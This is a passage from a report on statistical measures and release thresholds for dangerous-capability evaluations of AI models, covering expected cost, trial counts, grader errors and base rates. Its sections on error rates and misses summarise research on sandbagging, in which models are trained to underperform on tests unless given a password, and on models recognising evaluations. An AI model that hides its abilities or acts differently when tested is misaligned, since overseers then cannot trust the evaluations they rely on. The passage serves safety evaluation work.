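So people can disagree about both the base rate and how bad a miss is, and still agree on what to do. Someone who thinks that 10% of models are dangerous and that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm gets an α of 1. Someone who thinks that 1 in 1,000 are dangerous and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad gets almost exactly the same α, so both should use screen A. But if two people agree that a miss is 100 times as bad, and one thinks the base rate is 10% while the other thinks it is 1 in 1,000, the first should flag every model and the second should use screen B.

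Medical researchers often use a close relative of expected cost called net benefit. It is the share of all patients whom a test correctly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags divided by r:

Net benefit = TP/N − FP/(r × N)

Here N is the total number of patients. Researchers usually replace 1/r with p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of disease at which a doctor would start treatment. Net benefit equals the base rate minus (expected cost / r), so for a given r and base rate the two measures rank tests in the same order. With r = 10 and a base rate of 10%, screen A has a net benefit of 0.072 and screen B 0.067, against 0.01 for flagging every model and 0 for flagging none. Using A on 100 models is therefore as good as catching 7.2 dangerous ones with no false alarms. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because it is always 1 for the better blind policy, whereas that policy's net benefit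 changes with the costs and the base rate.

### The rule for a single release

For a decision about one model, the probability p that this particular model is dangerous takes the place of the base rate. The cutoff that minimises a classifier's expected cost then applies to the release as well, and the developer should hold the model back when:

p > 1/(1 + r)

If a miss costs 99 false alarms, the limit is 1%, and if it costs 999, the limit is 0.1%.

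The rule also works when false alarms are the more serious error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives it for donated kidneys, where the decision is whether to offer a kidney to patients in the standard order or route it differently. Its main results take a false negative to be half as costly as a false positive, so the limit is two thirds. (The paper calls this cost ratio β, but it is not the β in F-beta.)

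For AI releases, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the same rule in terms of odds, which allows release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/r. The paper calculates that a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as a delay would need a clean result from at least 915 trials if the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, and from at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

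The outer boundaries in the table of screens also follow from the rule. Of the 73 reference models that screen A passed, one was dangerous. At a base rate of 10%, a model that passes A therefore has a 1 in 73 chance of being dangerous, and the developer should hold it back anyway if r is above 72. Of the 10 models that B flagged, 7 were dangerous, so a developer with r below 0.43 should release a model even if B flags it. Outside these boundaries, neither screen can change the decision, so there is no point in running either.

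A developer who thinks a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm is well outside them. At a base rate of 10%, a clean result from either screen would not justify this developer's releasing a model. A screen with A's false-alarm rate would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 140 dangerous models for a clean result to justify release.

### More than two options

Holding back everything sounds extreme only because the example has just two options. OpenAI delayed its model Astra, restricted access to it and released it with safeguards, all within a few weeks. To include such options in the expected cost, add one row to the cost matrix for each. The costs below are invented, and the unit is the cost of delaying a harmless model.

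| Decision | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is harmless | Cheapest when the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 100 | 0 | below 0.12% |
| **Release with safeguards** | 20 | 0.1 | 0.12% to 0.67% |
| **Test further** | 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.67% to 13.6% |
| **Delay** | 0 | 1 | above 13.6% |

The cost of further testing depends partly on the decision that follows it. Suppose the extra test costs 0.1, misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and the developer then releases or delays the model according to the result. If releasing a dangerous model costs 100 and delaying a harmless one costs 1, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 for a dangerous model and 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 for a harmless one.

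If release and delay were the only options, the developer should delay any model with more than about a 1% probability of being dangerous. With all four options, delay has the lowest expected cost only once the probability reaches 13.6%. A developer who considered only release and delay would therefore delay many models that only needed another test.

To compute an evaluation's expected cost from this matrix, the evaluator needs the shares of dangerous and harmless models that the evaluation assigns to each option. Suppose that 1% of dangerous models are assigned to release, 9% to release with safeguards, 30% to further testing and 60% to delay, and that the shares for harmless models are 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%. The average cost is then 4.33 for a dangerous model and 0.056 for a harmless one, or 0.099 overall if 1% of models are dangerous. There are now four blind policies, one for each option,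 and testing every model further has the lowest expected cost, at 0.249. Dividing 0.099 by 0.249 gives a normalised expected cost of 0.40.

F-beta can't represent any of this. To calculate it, someone would have to count "test further" either as an alarm, which makes it equivalent to delay, or as no alarm, which makes it equivalent to release.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar method for AI release decisions. It estimates the expected harm from a model's cyber capabilities under several kinds of access and compares each estimate with a proposed acceptable range. For the most advanced models as of June 2026, only internal use was clearly within the range. Public access through an API (an interface for other software) was above it, and access for trusted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that the safeguards worked. This method differs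 from choosing the option with the lowest expected cost because it compares expected harm with a fixed limit, not with the cost of restricting the model.

### The argument for expected cost

In the 2025 article, Ferrer argues partly that F-beta is unnecessary, calling it an ad hoc alternative to expected cost, which is already in textbooks. Ferrer also argues that expected cost is more general, easier to interpret and adaptable to any application. Two common measures are special cases of it. The ordinary error rate is the expected cost when all errors cost the same. The balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, is the expected cost when the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the size of its class. On the 100 reference models, the balanced error rate counts one miss as much as nine false alarms. Anyone who uses either measure has therefore already chosen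 a cost ratio, and Ferrer would like them to choose it deliberately.

A developer can also use the same costs to score the evaluation and to decide about a release, by picking a screen by expected cost and then applying the 1/(1 + r) rule. If the developer picks the screen by F2 instead, the release decision still requires a cost ratio, which may contradict the one implied by the F2 score.

Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, show that a classifier with a better F1 score can lose money while one with a worse score earns it. They imagine a factory that uses a classifier to sort electronic components into long-lasting and short-lived ones, for use in different devices. One classifier has an F1 of 0.77 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the other has 0.59 and 0.62. Because putting a short-lived component in the wrong device costs $335, almost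 ten times as much as the opposite error, the first classifier loses $3.50 per component and the second earns $3.50.

They also argue more generally, from decision theory, that an acceptable measure must be a weighted sum of the four cells of the results table, with weights that don't depend on the results. F1 is not such a sum, so there is no application in which it ranks every pair of classifiers correctly. F-beta's implied cost ratio changes with the score for the same reason.

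The claim holds only if each additional error costs the same as the last, which isn't always true. If a security team can check only 50 alarms a day, the 51st false alarm may do far more harm than the first, because it could keep the team from checking a real one. A fixed cost per error is then only an approximation, though F-beta doesn't account for this limit either.

In cybersecurity, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, have tried to make the switch easier. They propose a cost score that uses the familiar precision and recall:

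C-score = (1/precision − 1) × recall + r × (1 − recall)

The expected cost per truly positive case equals the number of false alarms plus r times the number of misses, all divided by the number of truly positive cases. For screens A and B with r = 10, it is 2.8 and 3.3. It ranks evaluations by total cost and, like F-beta, can be computed without the number of true negatives.

Marwah and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five datasets, including network intrusions, phishing pages and credit card fraud. They compared the alarm threshold that maximised F1 with the one that minimised the C-score. With cost ratios of 0.1 and 10, the C-score thresholds reduced costs by 49% on average, with savings ranging from 10% to 86%. On one set of network intrusions with r = 10, minimising the C-score instead of maximising F1 lowered the threshold from 0.65 to 0.42. Recall rose from 0.961 to 0.993,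 precision fell from 0.949 to 0.885, and the cost fell by 53%.

Some saving was inevitable, since a threshold chosen to minimise a cost should beat one chosen for another purpose. The comparison was only with F1, and an F-beta score with a well-chosen β would have come closer. But finding that β requires knowing the cost ratio and the resulting score, and someone who knows the cost ratio can use it directly. Like F-beta, the C-score uses precision, which depends on the base rate of the test set, so anyone who expects a different base rate in use has to recalculate precision first.

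### The precedent of speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used expected cost for many years in its public evaluations of speaker recognition, which began in 1996. The task is to decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. NIST publishes the cost of each type of error and the assumed base rate in each evaluation plan, and it reports the normalised cost.

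| Evaluation | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Assumed base rate | Weight of the false-alarm rate relative to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2010** | 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| **2010, core test** | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 999 |
| **2012** | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.1% | 99 and 999 |
| **2020 challenge** | 1 | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| **2021** | 1 | 1 | 1% and 5% | 99 and 19 |
| **2024** | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5% | 99 and 199 |

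NIST (2010) made the biggest change by cutting both the cost of a miss and the assumed base rate by a factor of ten, which made false alarms about a hundred times as important relative to misses. NIST also calculated the old cost so that people could compare the results with those from earlier years. NIST (2010) also notes that the assumed base rate is "definitely not the same" as the share of matching speakers in the test data.

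A likely reason for the change is that intelligence agencies search through large numbers of recordings and can't follow up many false matches. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) describes low false-alarm rates as the region of interest for intelligence applications. The participants responded to the new costs, and *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) found that many systems had lower false-alarm rates than before.

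Two years later, NIST (2012) began averaging the normalised costs at two base rates, partly to make the measure more stable. NIST (2020) used a single base rate of 5% for a separate challenge, while NIST (2021) and NIST (2024) went back to averaging two. Since 2010, NIST has kept both costs at 1 and changed only the base rates. Changing the base rate can have the same effect on the ranking as changing the costs, because the ranking depends only on the combination of cost ratio and base rate.

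NIST's evaluations are good evidence that a public body can state its costs, revise them and still compare results over time. They are weaker evidence that anyone can estimate the costs of AI risk, because NIST chose round numbers to represent a type of application and didn't have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe.

### Objections

Expected cost can look more exact than it is. When NIST raised the weight on false alarms, a team that included Brno University of Technology found few or no false alarms in its earlier test data at the new, stricter threshold. According to the *ABC system description for NIST SRE 2010*, this made the false-alarm rate "very unreliable" to measure. Some recordings also had the wrong speaker label, so a system that matched them correctly was penalized a thousand times as heavily as for a miss. Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition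 Evaluation (SRE10)*, estimated that measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% required about 30,000 comparisons between non-matching speakers in each test condition. NIST supplied about 300,000 where it could, by pairing up all the speakers it had.

Nobody can supply that many AI models, especially dangerous ones. When r is large, expected cost depends mostly on the miss rate, and screen A's miss rate comes from a single missed model. If A had missed two, its break-even cost ratio with B would be 15 instead of 7.5, and flagging everything would start to have a lower expected cost than A at a ratio of 36 instead of 72. A difference between 0.28 and 0.33 therefore means little, but F-beta scores come from the same few models and are just as fragile.

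A more basic complaint is that nobody knows the costs. Lombardo and colleagues, who favour cost-based measures, acknowledge that costs can be hard to estimate and often vary from case to case. One dangerous model may be barely over the capability threshold and another far beyond it, but with a single r, missing either one counts as equally bad.

Dyrland and colleagues found that even when costs were wrong by as much as 20% of the largest value at stake, a measure based on them still ranked more pairs of classifiers correctly than F1 or other popular measures did. This is reassuring for a factory, but estimates of r for AI risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the result doesn't cover errors of that size.

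But a rough estimate of r is often enough to choose between options. If r is anywhere from 100 to 10,000 and the base rate is between 1% and 10%, screen B never has the lowest expected cost, so the developer only has to choose between screen A and flagging everything. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* offers software that scores classifiers over such a range of plausible cost ratios. A developer who doesn't state a cost ratio still implies something about it by deciding whether to release a model. For example, a developer who releases a model with an estimated 2% probability of being dangerous is acting as if a miss were at most 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

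Finally, someone could choose the costs to get the answer they want. The usual protection is to fix the measure early. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* advises choosing it before choosing the models and even the data, and not changing it after seeing the results without a very good reason. NIST's 2021 plan, which includes the costs and base rates, is dated five months before the workshop on the results.

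Even without such a rule, stated costs are easier to challenge than a β. A developer that wanted to use screen B at a base rate of 10% could declare that r is 7, but it would then have to argue publicly that releasing a dangerous model is only as bad as needlessly restricting seven harmless ones. It could also justify screen B by reporting F2, without having to make that argument.

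## How to estimate error rates and the base rate

The F-beta score and expected cost both depend on how often an evaluation misses dangerous models and how often it raises false alarms. The direct way to estimate these rates is to run the evaluation on reference models, some with the capability and some without, and count the errors.

Dangerous reference models are scarce, so researchers sometimes make their own. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during tests. One team trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let this team confirm that the hidden ability was there. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the two sandbaggers. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the other three models, so its miss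 rate was 1 in 2 and its false-alarm rate was 3 in 3. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues made ten models, including those for a practice round, and say that this is too few to estimate detection rates.

Ten dangerous reference models are also too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. In the earlier example, screen A missed one of ten, so its estimated miss rate is 10%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is 10%, A's expected cost could range from 0.18 to 0.63, and its F2 on the 100 reference models from 0.44 to 0.73. Screen B's figures, 0.33 and 0.70, fall within these ranges, so the developer can't tell from either measure which screen is better. Even if A had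 caught all ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

A developer who considers a miss a thousand times as bad as a false alarm needs much more data. To show with 95% confidence that a screen misses fewer than the required 1 in 140 dangerous models, the developer would need to test it on about 420 dangerous reference models without a miss.

The labels on the reference models may be wrong too. Shah and colleagues point out that capability thresholds can be fairly abstract, and that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Testers therefore use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. If a reference model is labeled harmless only because it failed a substitute test, an alarm on it may be correct.

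### What a clean result is worth

An evaluator with few reference models can instead calculate a miss rate from the number of trials in the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur supposes that a model produces harmful output in a fixed share of trials, its harm rate. The chance that n independent trials produce no harmful output is then (1 − harm rate)ⁿ. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and it is the test's miss rate for a model with that harm rate.

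| Harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 1,000** | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 10,000** | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| **1 in 100,000** | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. A model that does harm in one of every thousand trials on average would do no harm in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing such a model to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts. If a model does no harm on 520 prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

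To say how far a clean sheet should change someone's mind, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. If a dangerous model has a harm rate of p₁ and an acceptable one has a harm rate of p₀, then for a clean sheet:

Likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur mostly takes p₀ to be half of p₁. With 520 prompts and a p₁ of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior probability of danger to 43%. If p₁ is 1 in 100 instead, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

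Kaur also compares a test with no failures to a test with exactly one. The two results are equally strong evidence when p₁ is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. At lower harm rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54 when p₁ is 1 in 1,000. At very low harm rates, it almost doubles the odds, while a test with no failures hardly changes them.

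A clean result is stronger evidence of safety at higher harm rates, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing clean results altogether. But once p₁ is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would probably have failed more often. So p₁ must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to be evidence of danger and a clean result to be stronger evidence of safety.

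All of this concerns how often a model does harm. Some capability thresholds depend instead on whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all, and Kaur finds that a run of tests without a dangerous result, however long, is almost no evidence about that. An attacker who needs one working exploit may tolerate 9,999 failures first, provided that someone can tell which attempt worked.

### Success rates on safe models

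The formula also covers human experts and automated attackers who adapt to the model's answers, with p₁ and p₀ as the shares of dangerous and acceptable models on which the procedure succeeds. If a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds of danger by 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns together divide the odds by only 7.6. If it succeeds against 90% of both groups, its failures provide no evidence.

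A 90% success rate is therefore impressive only if the attackers rarely succeed against safe models, and published attack success rates usually come without the rate for safe models. Interpreting a screen's result also requires both error rates. A clean result multiplies the odds of danger by the miss rate divided by (1 − the false-alarm rate), which for screen A is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth.

Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models known to have a capability, but that almost none report how often their tests detect it. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in an adaptive campaign as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, has run one trial.

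### How many trials the costs require

The cost ratio r determines how strong the evidence has to be. Under the 1/(1 + r) rule, a developer can release a model if the odds of danger are at most 1/r. The odds after a clean sheet are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the largest acceptable likelihood ratio, which Kaur calls τ (tau), is:

τ = 1 / (r × prior odds)

If r is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01, which is why the regulator in the previous section needed 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, τ is 0.09 and about 480 clean trials are enough at a harm rate of 1%. If the prior odds are 1 to 999, τ is above 1 and the developer could release the model without testing it.

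The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. Starting from even odds, raising the cost ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the number of trials. Lowering the harm rate by a factor of 100 multiplies it by about 100. Two people planning a test can therefore disagree widely about the cost of a miss and still want tests of similar size, but they need to agree on how rare a harmful output they are looking for.

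Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as something to prove. The evaluator assumes that the model succeeds at least as often as some safety threshold, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds too rarely for it to be plausible. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, 299 trials without a success are enough. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator needs 473 trials. They applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

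They also cover evaluations of several capabilities at once, where the chances of error add up. Their simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted error for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of clean trials needed for each rises from 299 to 528.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed. The evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that this method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The evaluator has to set the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping when the result looks good raises the error rate above the stated 5%. *CELEUS* (2026) uses a running score that stays valid whenever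 the evaluator stops. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the test prompts represent actual use. Neither assumption is safe, and there are other reasons to expect more misses than the formulas predict.

### Why evaluations miss more than their formulas predict

The tests may simply be too easy or too hard to detect the danger in question. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests ordered by the severity of the danger that each can reveal. The tests have a certain sensitivity at each level of danger, and the highest level they detect serves as the estimate of how dangerous the model is. The chance of missing that a model has crossed a capability threshold is:

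Miss probability = exp(−S)

Here S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. Tests below the threshold don't contribute to S.

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. If the tests are modestly sensitive at every level, the chance of never detecting that the threshold has been crossed is just under 10%. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, perhaps for lack of money to build harder tests, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies above the drop, the chance exceeds 80%. These numbers are hypothetical, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is difficult to infer. Their model also leaves out false alarms. It is more useful for deciding which tests to build next than for estimating a miss rate.

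Weak elicitation is probably the best-documented cause of misses. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, with better prompts, tools or training, or with more time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got from the model and what someone else could get. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

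Even simple changes help, such as letting a model use more tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 leading models with much larger token budgets than usual. They found that a failure under the usual limits may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this research, measures cyberattack skills by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. If a capability threshold were eight hours, the evaluation would raise an alarm only with the larger budget. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within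 its usual budget.

Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. Reference models are usually older, so a screen with a fixed token budget may catch every dangerous reference model and still miss a new model that needs more tokens to show what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim without its elicitation setup is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

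Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, since nobody can show that elicitation was complete. But they allow that evaluations could in principle assess misuse if testers are better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Testers may have the advantage of being able to train the model themselves, provided that attackers can't steal a copy and do the same.

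A model may also do worse because it recognises the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the evaluation 76% to 89% of the time. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

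The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. If the new model recognises the test and the reference model doesn't, the sensitivity estimated from the reference model would be too high.

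Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. But a developer who wants to know what a model can do cares more about its full performance than about whether it was sandbagging. The method may work less well outside the experiment, because a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. Barnett and Thiergart add that humans can't correctly demonstrate a skill they don't have.

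Similar prompts reduce a test's effective sample size. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the harm rate is 1%, this raises the chance that the test finds no harmful responses from 0.5% to roughly 20%.

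The prompts may also be unlike anything users write. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, however, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

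### Errors by automatic graders

Large tests need automatic graders, usually other language models, which miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. If a grader catches only half of the harmful outputs, the test detects harm at half the true rate, so the evaluator needs about twice as many trials. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it will almost certainly flag at least one response in a test of 520 prompts, even if the model is perfectly safe.

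*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic grader with three experts on questions about chemical and biological weapons. On a 100-point scale, the grader rated the harmfulness of the outputs 18.4 points higher than the experts did, which would cause false alarms. It also rated the models' defences against manipulation 23.8 points higher, which would cause misses. It ranked the models in roughly the same order as the experts did, so the paper uses it to rank models but not to measure absolute risk.

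An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the usual formula, which in the terms used here is:

True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful outputs, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones and flags 12% of a model's outputs overall. The corrected harm rate is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 3%. If the grader had flagged 9% overall, the corrected rate would be negative. Negative rates occur in practice when an error rate is estimated from too few examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, used the formula with an error rate based on three labelled cases, and three of its four corrected results were negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge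 Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a test of whether a failure rate exceeds a threshold when the grader is imperfect.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. A grader's error rates can also depend on which model's answers it grades. When Fiedler had one grader mark biology answers from two models, the denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying the grader's error rates on one model to both could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. An evaluator who measures a grader's error rates on reference models and applies them to a new model takes the same risk.

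### Where a base rate could come from

You can't estimate the base rate needed to calculate expected cost from the reference set. In the example, 10 of the 100 reference models are dangerous, but that proportion only reflects how the developer assembled the set.

One way to estimate the base rate is to count how many earlier models a screen flagged and correct for the screen's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction used for LLM graders is the classic formula for estimating prevalence, the medical term for a base rate. If screen A flagged 50 of 200 recent models, the estimated base rate would be (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 7%. But A's 20% false-alarm rate was measured on 90 harmless models, and the true rate could be from about 12% to 30%. At 12% the estimated base rate would be 17%, and at 25% or more it would be zero.

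Earlier models are also a poor guide to the base rate because later ones are more capable. Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months and found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family. AISI ran seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. With the same token budget, a model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. If no earlier model has crossed a threshold, the historical base rate is zero, but the next model may be likely to cross it.

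Extrapolating the trend makes more sense, but trends can go out of date within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since beaten the projections. The task lengths are also partly estimates, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' judgment for the rest.

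Elicitation can affect a forecast more than the assumed trend does. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a task length of 16 hours. If the best models start from the 2 hours they managed on the small budget, they would reach the threshold in 24 months if task length doubles every 8 months, or in 14 months if it doubles every 4.7. If they start from the 14 hours they managed on the large budget, they would reach it in about a month.

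Developers also look for precursors, easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursor, its successor is less likely to have the dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two skills may appear at once, or so close together that the developer doesn't test in between. Bova and colleagues warn that relying heavily on past estimates can lead evaluators to set their tests at the wrong level, so that the next estimate is too low as well.

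Expert forecasters can consider what a trend leaves out, such as a new training method. But Kaur lists structured expert elicitation as evidence that still lacks a comparable statistical treatment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give a forecast against a clean test result. A developer could reasonably calculate expected cost with several base rates, including one that assumes the new model is a larger advance than the last model was.

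### When better measurement matters more than the cost dispute

With a base rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%, a clean result from screen A justifies release if r is at most 72. But one observed miss in ten cases is compatible with true miss rates from 0.3% to 45%, and over that range the limit on r falls from about 2,800 to 16. Even if people agreed on whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the right decision would still depend on the miss rate, which nobody knows.

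Someone who has to decide now can average over the possible miss rates. If every miss rate seemed equally likely before the test, one miss in ten gives an average of 2 in 12, or 17%. The limit on r then falls from 72 to 43, so the small sample is a reason for caution.

If the developer had tested 100 dangerous reference models and screen A had missed ten, the limit would be somewhere between 41 and 147. A person whose r is 500 should then hold the model back and one whose r is 20 should release it, so the decision would depend on how they weigh the costs. But testing more reference models reduces only the error due to chance. If the new model is better than the older ones at recognising tests, or needs a larger budget to show its abilities, the screen might miss 30% of models like it. The limit would then be 24, however many older models the developer had tested.

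Measuring screen A more precisely wouldn't help people who all put r above 2,800. At a base rate of 10%, they should hold the model back at any miss rate in the original range, unless they find a more sensitive screen or other evidence that the model is safe.

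## How to put a cost on a miss and on a false alarm

To defend a cost ratio of 50 rather than 500, a developer has to estimate the cost of a miss and of a false alarm in the same unit. Even people who are sure that a miss is worse rarely say by how much. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) consider a miss "more costly than a false alarm" and recommend studies large enough to keep the risk of each error at 5%. That standard is strict for misses, but it doesn't specify how much worse a miss is. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have published enough figures to attempt the calculation.

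### What goes into the cost of a miss

When a miss leads to an unprotected release, its expected cost is roughly:

Cost of a miss = added probability of harm × size of the harm × share that other defences fail to prevent

The first factor counts only *added* probability because attackers already have textbooks, search engines and other AI models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring what a model adds by dividing people's performance on a harmful task when they use the model by their performance when they use ordinary tools. A result of 5 means people do five times as well with the model. This doesn't make an attack five times as likely, since an attacker who gets past one step can still fail at the next.

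The other defences include the police, software updates, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The developer may also notice the misuse and withdraw the model. If it withdraws the model after a month, the cost is about a twelfth of what it would have been over a year. But nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once the developer has published them.

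### Estimates for biological weapons

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The difference is an added risk of 1.2 percentage points a year.

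Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers mean the higher risk applies now. But someone who learns that the test was easier for AI than expected could reasonably decide that passing it means less.

In the survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about 89% of the added risk. However, a developer that had missed the capability would have had no reason to install the jailbreak protection, so the share prevented after a miss is probably lower.

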